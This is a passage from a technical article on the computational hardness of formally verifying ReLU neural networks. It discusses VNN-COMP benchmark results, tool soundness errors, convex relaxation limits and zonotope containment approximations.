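One of the three tools, nnenum from Stony Brook University, is based on star sets. It ran on 64 virtual processors, which gave it about 7,400 processor-seconds per instance. Even at a ten-thousandth of a second per region, it could not have visited more than about 74 million regions. It can avoid visiting every region partly because it tries coarser enclosures of the reachable set before exact ones, which can settle many regions together. NNV, which solved 59 per cent of the instances, also starts with approximations and uses its exact mode only if they fail, so this figure does not measure pure enumeration.

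The networks probably also have far fewer regions than the bound allows. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick proved that randomly initialised networks with N neurons and d inputs have on average at most about N^d/d! activation patterns, whatever their depth, up to factors that depend on the weights and the size of the input set. In their experiments, the count stayed near this level during training. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the estimate is 300^5/5! ≈ 2 × 10^10, up to the same factors. This estimate is for random networks of the same size as ACAS Xu, and the number of regions in ACAS Xu itself could differ.

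Verification can be hard even when a network has few inputs. Another competition benchmark, cersyve, checks safety certificates for controllers with two to six inputs. Its networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, compared with 13,000 for ACAS Xu, but the property has to hold on the entire state space. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, while PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, solved eight and NNV solved three.

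### The 2025 competition

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95 per cent. But 1,080 of these instances come from a single benchmark with small networks. The table compares α,β-CROWN with PyRAT, which came third, on five benchmarks with known time limits. The last benchmark belongs to a separate extended track.

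| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 99.5% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 64.5% | 43.0% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 s | 87.5% | 51.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 62.5% | 41.5% |

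The image benchmarks leave out instances that a simple bounding method can verify, so the share of instances solved understates how often tools succeed on randomly chosen images. The benchmarks also show that neither the number of inputs nor the number of parameters determines how hard verification is. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on combining linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The competition continued in Lisbon in 2026, again with standard formats and hardware, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

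SAT ReLU, a 2025 benchmark, consists of instances like those in the first NP-hardness proofs. It encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, in networks with one hidden layer. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and 100 variables have about 1.3 × 10^30 possible assignments, yet three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved every instance. An NP-hardness proof shows that some formulas lead to hard networks, but random formulas of this size need not be among them.

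The same benchmark shows how much harder it can be to prove a property than to refute one. PyRAT found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. The star-set tool nnenum solved 35 of the satisfiable formulas and 9 of the unsatisfiable ones.

For two-level lattice networks with two inputs, the hyperplane count in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives at most 2,033,137 cells when the network has 64 affine functions, the largest size in the benchmark. A specialised program could enumerate them all. But nnenum found all 17 counterexamples and proved only one of the 15 true properties, while α,β-CROWN solved all 32 instances. A likely reason for nnenum's missing proofs is that a general tool works through the many neurons that compute minima and maxima, and doesn't use the lattice structure.

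### When a tool says "safe"

Users can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But "safe" verdicts have no short proofs in general unless NP equals coNP, so users mostly have to trust the tool. The competition gives some idea of how risky that trust is.

All 50 properties in the benchmark SoundnessBench are false, but their counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as true, and CORA 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers also designed the benchmark.

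The organisers did not initially penalise these wrong answers, because a counterexample had to violate the property when they reran it, with no tolerance for rounding errors, which differ between processors. When they allowed a tolerance of 10^(−6), the number of incorrect answers rose by 12 for NeuralSAT, 18 for CORA and 19 for NNV. NNV had declared 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties true, although α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29. For large networks, NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

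Kaulen and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of "safe" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

### Proposed ways around the bounds

Even if ordinary networks have small or sparse weights, this does not rule out the hard cases, because the weights of the clique networks are both small and sparse.

Using the low dimension of the data is a more promising idea. Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that high-dimensional data lies near a surface of much lower dimension. This reduces the number of inputs only if the property is limited to a surface with an explicit description. The assumption doesn't constrain how the network behaves off the surface, and a robustness check on a ball around an image includes inputs that no camera would produce. Suppose a ReLU network G with k inputs generates the points on the surface. Then f(G(u)) has only k inputs, but it contains the hidden layers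 of both networks, so the exponent (ℓ−1)d has a smaller d and a larger ℓ.

The competition's cGAN benchmark uses this approach. Its networks generate an image of a vehicle from a distance and four noise values, then estimate the distance from the image. The images have up to 64 × 64 pixels, but the combined network has only five inputs. Three tools solved all 21 instances. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so its usefulness depends on how well the generator represents real camera images.

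Input-convex networks compute only convex functions. This makes the L_1-Lipschitz constant easy to compute, though not the L_2-constant. The maximum over a box also occurs at one of its 2^d corners, so with ten inputs, 1,024 evaluations are enough to determine whether the output exceeds a threshold on the box. However, these networks are less expressive. For example, the set of inputs with f(x) ≤ 0 is always convex, so a classifier that accepts these inputs cannot accept two separate clusters while rejecting the space between them.

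Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. A neuron is unstable if it is active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others. With u unstable neurons, a tool has at most 2^u activation patterns to check, however large the network is. Verifying a network with a million neurons, 15 of them unstable, takes at most 32,768 linear programs. Training with interval bound propagation penalises wide bounds on the neurons' values, which tends to make more neurons stable. But this can reduce accuracy, and nothing guarantees that u will be small on the input sets that matter.

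The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark does the opposite: it rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. On a mixture of original and rewritten instances, α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent, PyRAT 35 per cent and nnenum 11 per cent. So the difficulty depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself.

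### The limits of convex relaxations

Incomplete tools gain speed by not guaranteeing an answer. They replace every ReLU by a convex set such as the triangle above, compute a bound, and report "unknown" if the bound is too weak. A "safe" verdict can be trusted if the calculation is correct.

The lower bounds also limit how tightly a relaxation can bound a network's maximum. Unless FPT = W[1], no relaxation can compute the maximum of every 2-layer network in FPT time, either exactly or within a fixed factor.

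The triangle relaxation can give loose bounds on the clique networks. If a node spike is in the middle of an interval that extends a distance L ≥ 1/8 to either side, the relaxation treats the spike's three neurons separately and gives an upper bound of 8L, whereas the true maximum is 1. The bound is exact only at L = 1/8, when the interval is as narrow as the spike. A tool that relies on this relaxation must therefore cut the input space into very small pieces around the labels, or split on the neurons.

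Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that no ReLU network for the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds on all boxes from a relaxation that treats neurons individually, so rewriting the network does not always help. In 2026, Mao, Zhang and Vechev showed that relaxations of several neurons together also remain inexact for general networks, even if they capture any fixed number of neurons and layers optimally. They also showed that a tool can get exact bounds by adding a polynomial number of suitable neurons to the network, or by dividing the input set into convex pieces. The lower bounds imply that on some networks, at least one step of any such exact method must take a lot of computation, whether that is finding the neurons or pieces or computing the relaxation.

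### Approximate zonotope containment

For 2-layer networks without biases, zonotope containment suggests another kind of approximation. One can look for the largest α such that α·Z⁺ fits inside Z⁻, instead of deciding whether Z⁺ itself does. The network is safe if α is at least 1.

*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Russo and Skorupinski, 2026) studies how well an algorithm can approximate this number, α. The outer body can be any convex body for which a subroutine can test whether a point belongs to it. For a zonotope, a linear program does this. By binary search, approximating α is equivalent to a gap problem in which the algorithm only has to distinguish clear containment from clear non-containment.

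Approximating α is consistent with the theorem that no efficient algorithm can approximate a network's maximum within any factor. The maximum is the largest difference between the network's positive and negative parts, while α is the smallest ratio of the negative part to the positive part. When the two parts are nearly equal, their ratio is close to 1, whether their difference is positive, zero or negative.

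In the six-node graph from the clique reduction, for example, nodes 1, 4 and 13 form a triangle. At (1, 4, 13, 1), the positive part of the homogenised network is 6 and the negative part is 5. No input gives a smaller ratio of negative to positive part, so α is 5/6. Removing the edge between 4 and 13 raises α to 1. In general, with T spikes, α is at least (T − 1)/T even if a clique exists. For cliques of size 10, T is 55, so an algorithm must distinguish 1 from a value of at least 54/55. A constant-factor approximation can therefore certify networks with a large enough margin but cannot decide the hard instances.

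*Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) gives a numerical example of a related problem, finding the smallest scaling of an ellipsoid that contains a given zonotope. Computing this exactly is NP-hard. The approximate method gives 3.89 and guarantees that the true value is at least √(2/π) times that, or 3.10. The exact value is about 3.67. An engineer who needs the factor to be below 4 can stop after the approximation, but one who needs it to be below 3.8 has to do the exact computation.

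### Are the hard instances artificial?

A practitioner may object that nobody trains a network to detect cliques. The hard networks contain thousands of narrow spikes at carefully chosen positions, and there is no reason to expect these in a network trained on flight data. Both ACAS Xu and Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, in which depth does not appear in the exponent, support this objection.

The estimate for random weights still has d in the exponent, and it describes an average, while a safety engineer has to verify one particular network. To turn practical success into a guarantee, researchers would need a condition that trained networks typically satisfy, that a program can check quickly, and that makes verification fast. None of the candidates above meets all three requirements. Input-convexity is easy to check and helps with some questions, but most networks are not input-convex. Having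 few unstable neurons makes verification fast, but ordinary training does not ensure it.

Trained networks can also be hard for current tools. The wine-quality network that ExLipBaB could not finish in 12 hours has only 48 hidden neurons and was not built to encode a clique problem. This result covers one algorithm on one computer, and another method might solve the same network quickly. Hardness theorems cannot rule this out, because for any single network a trivial program can print the stored answer.

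The objection is therefore a good reason not to predict running times from the theorems, but it does not guarantee that a complete tool will be fast on every network with, say, 20 inputs and one hidden layer. Running the tool on a particular controller gives better evidence for that controller than either the lower bound or a competition score. If the tool times out, the property remains undecided, and the engineer can shrink the input set, retrain the network or accept a weaker bound.
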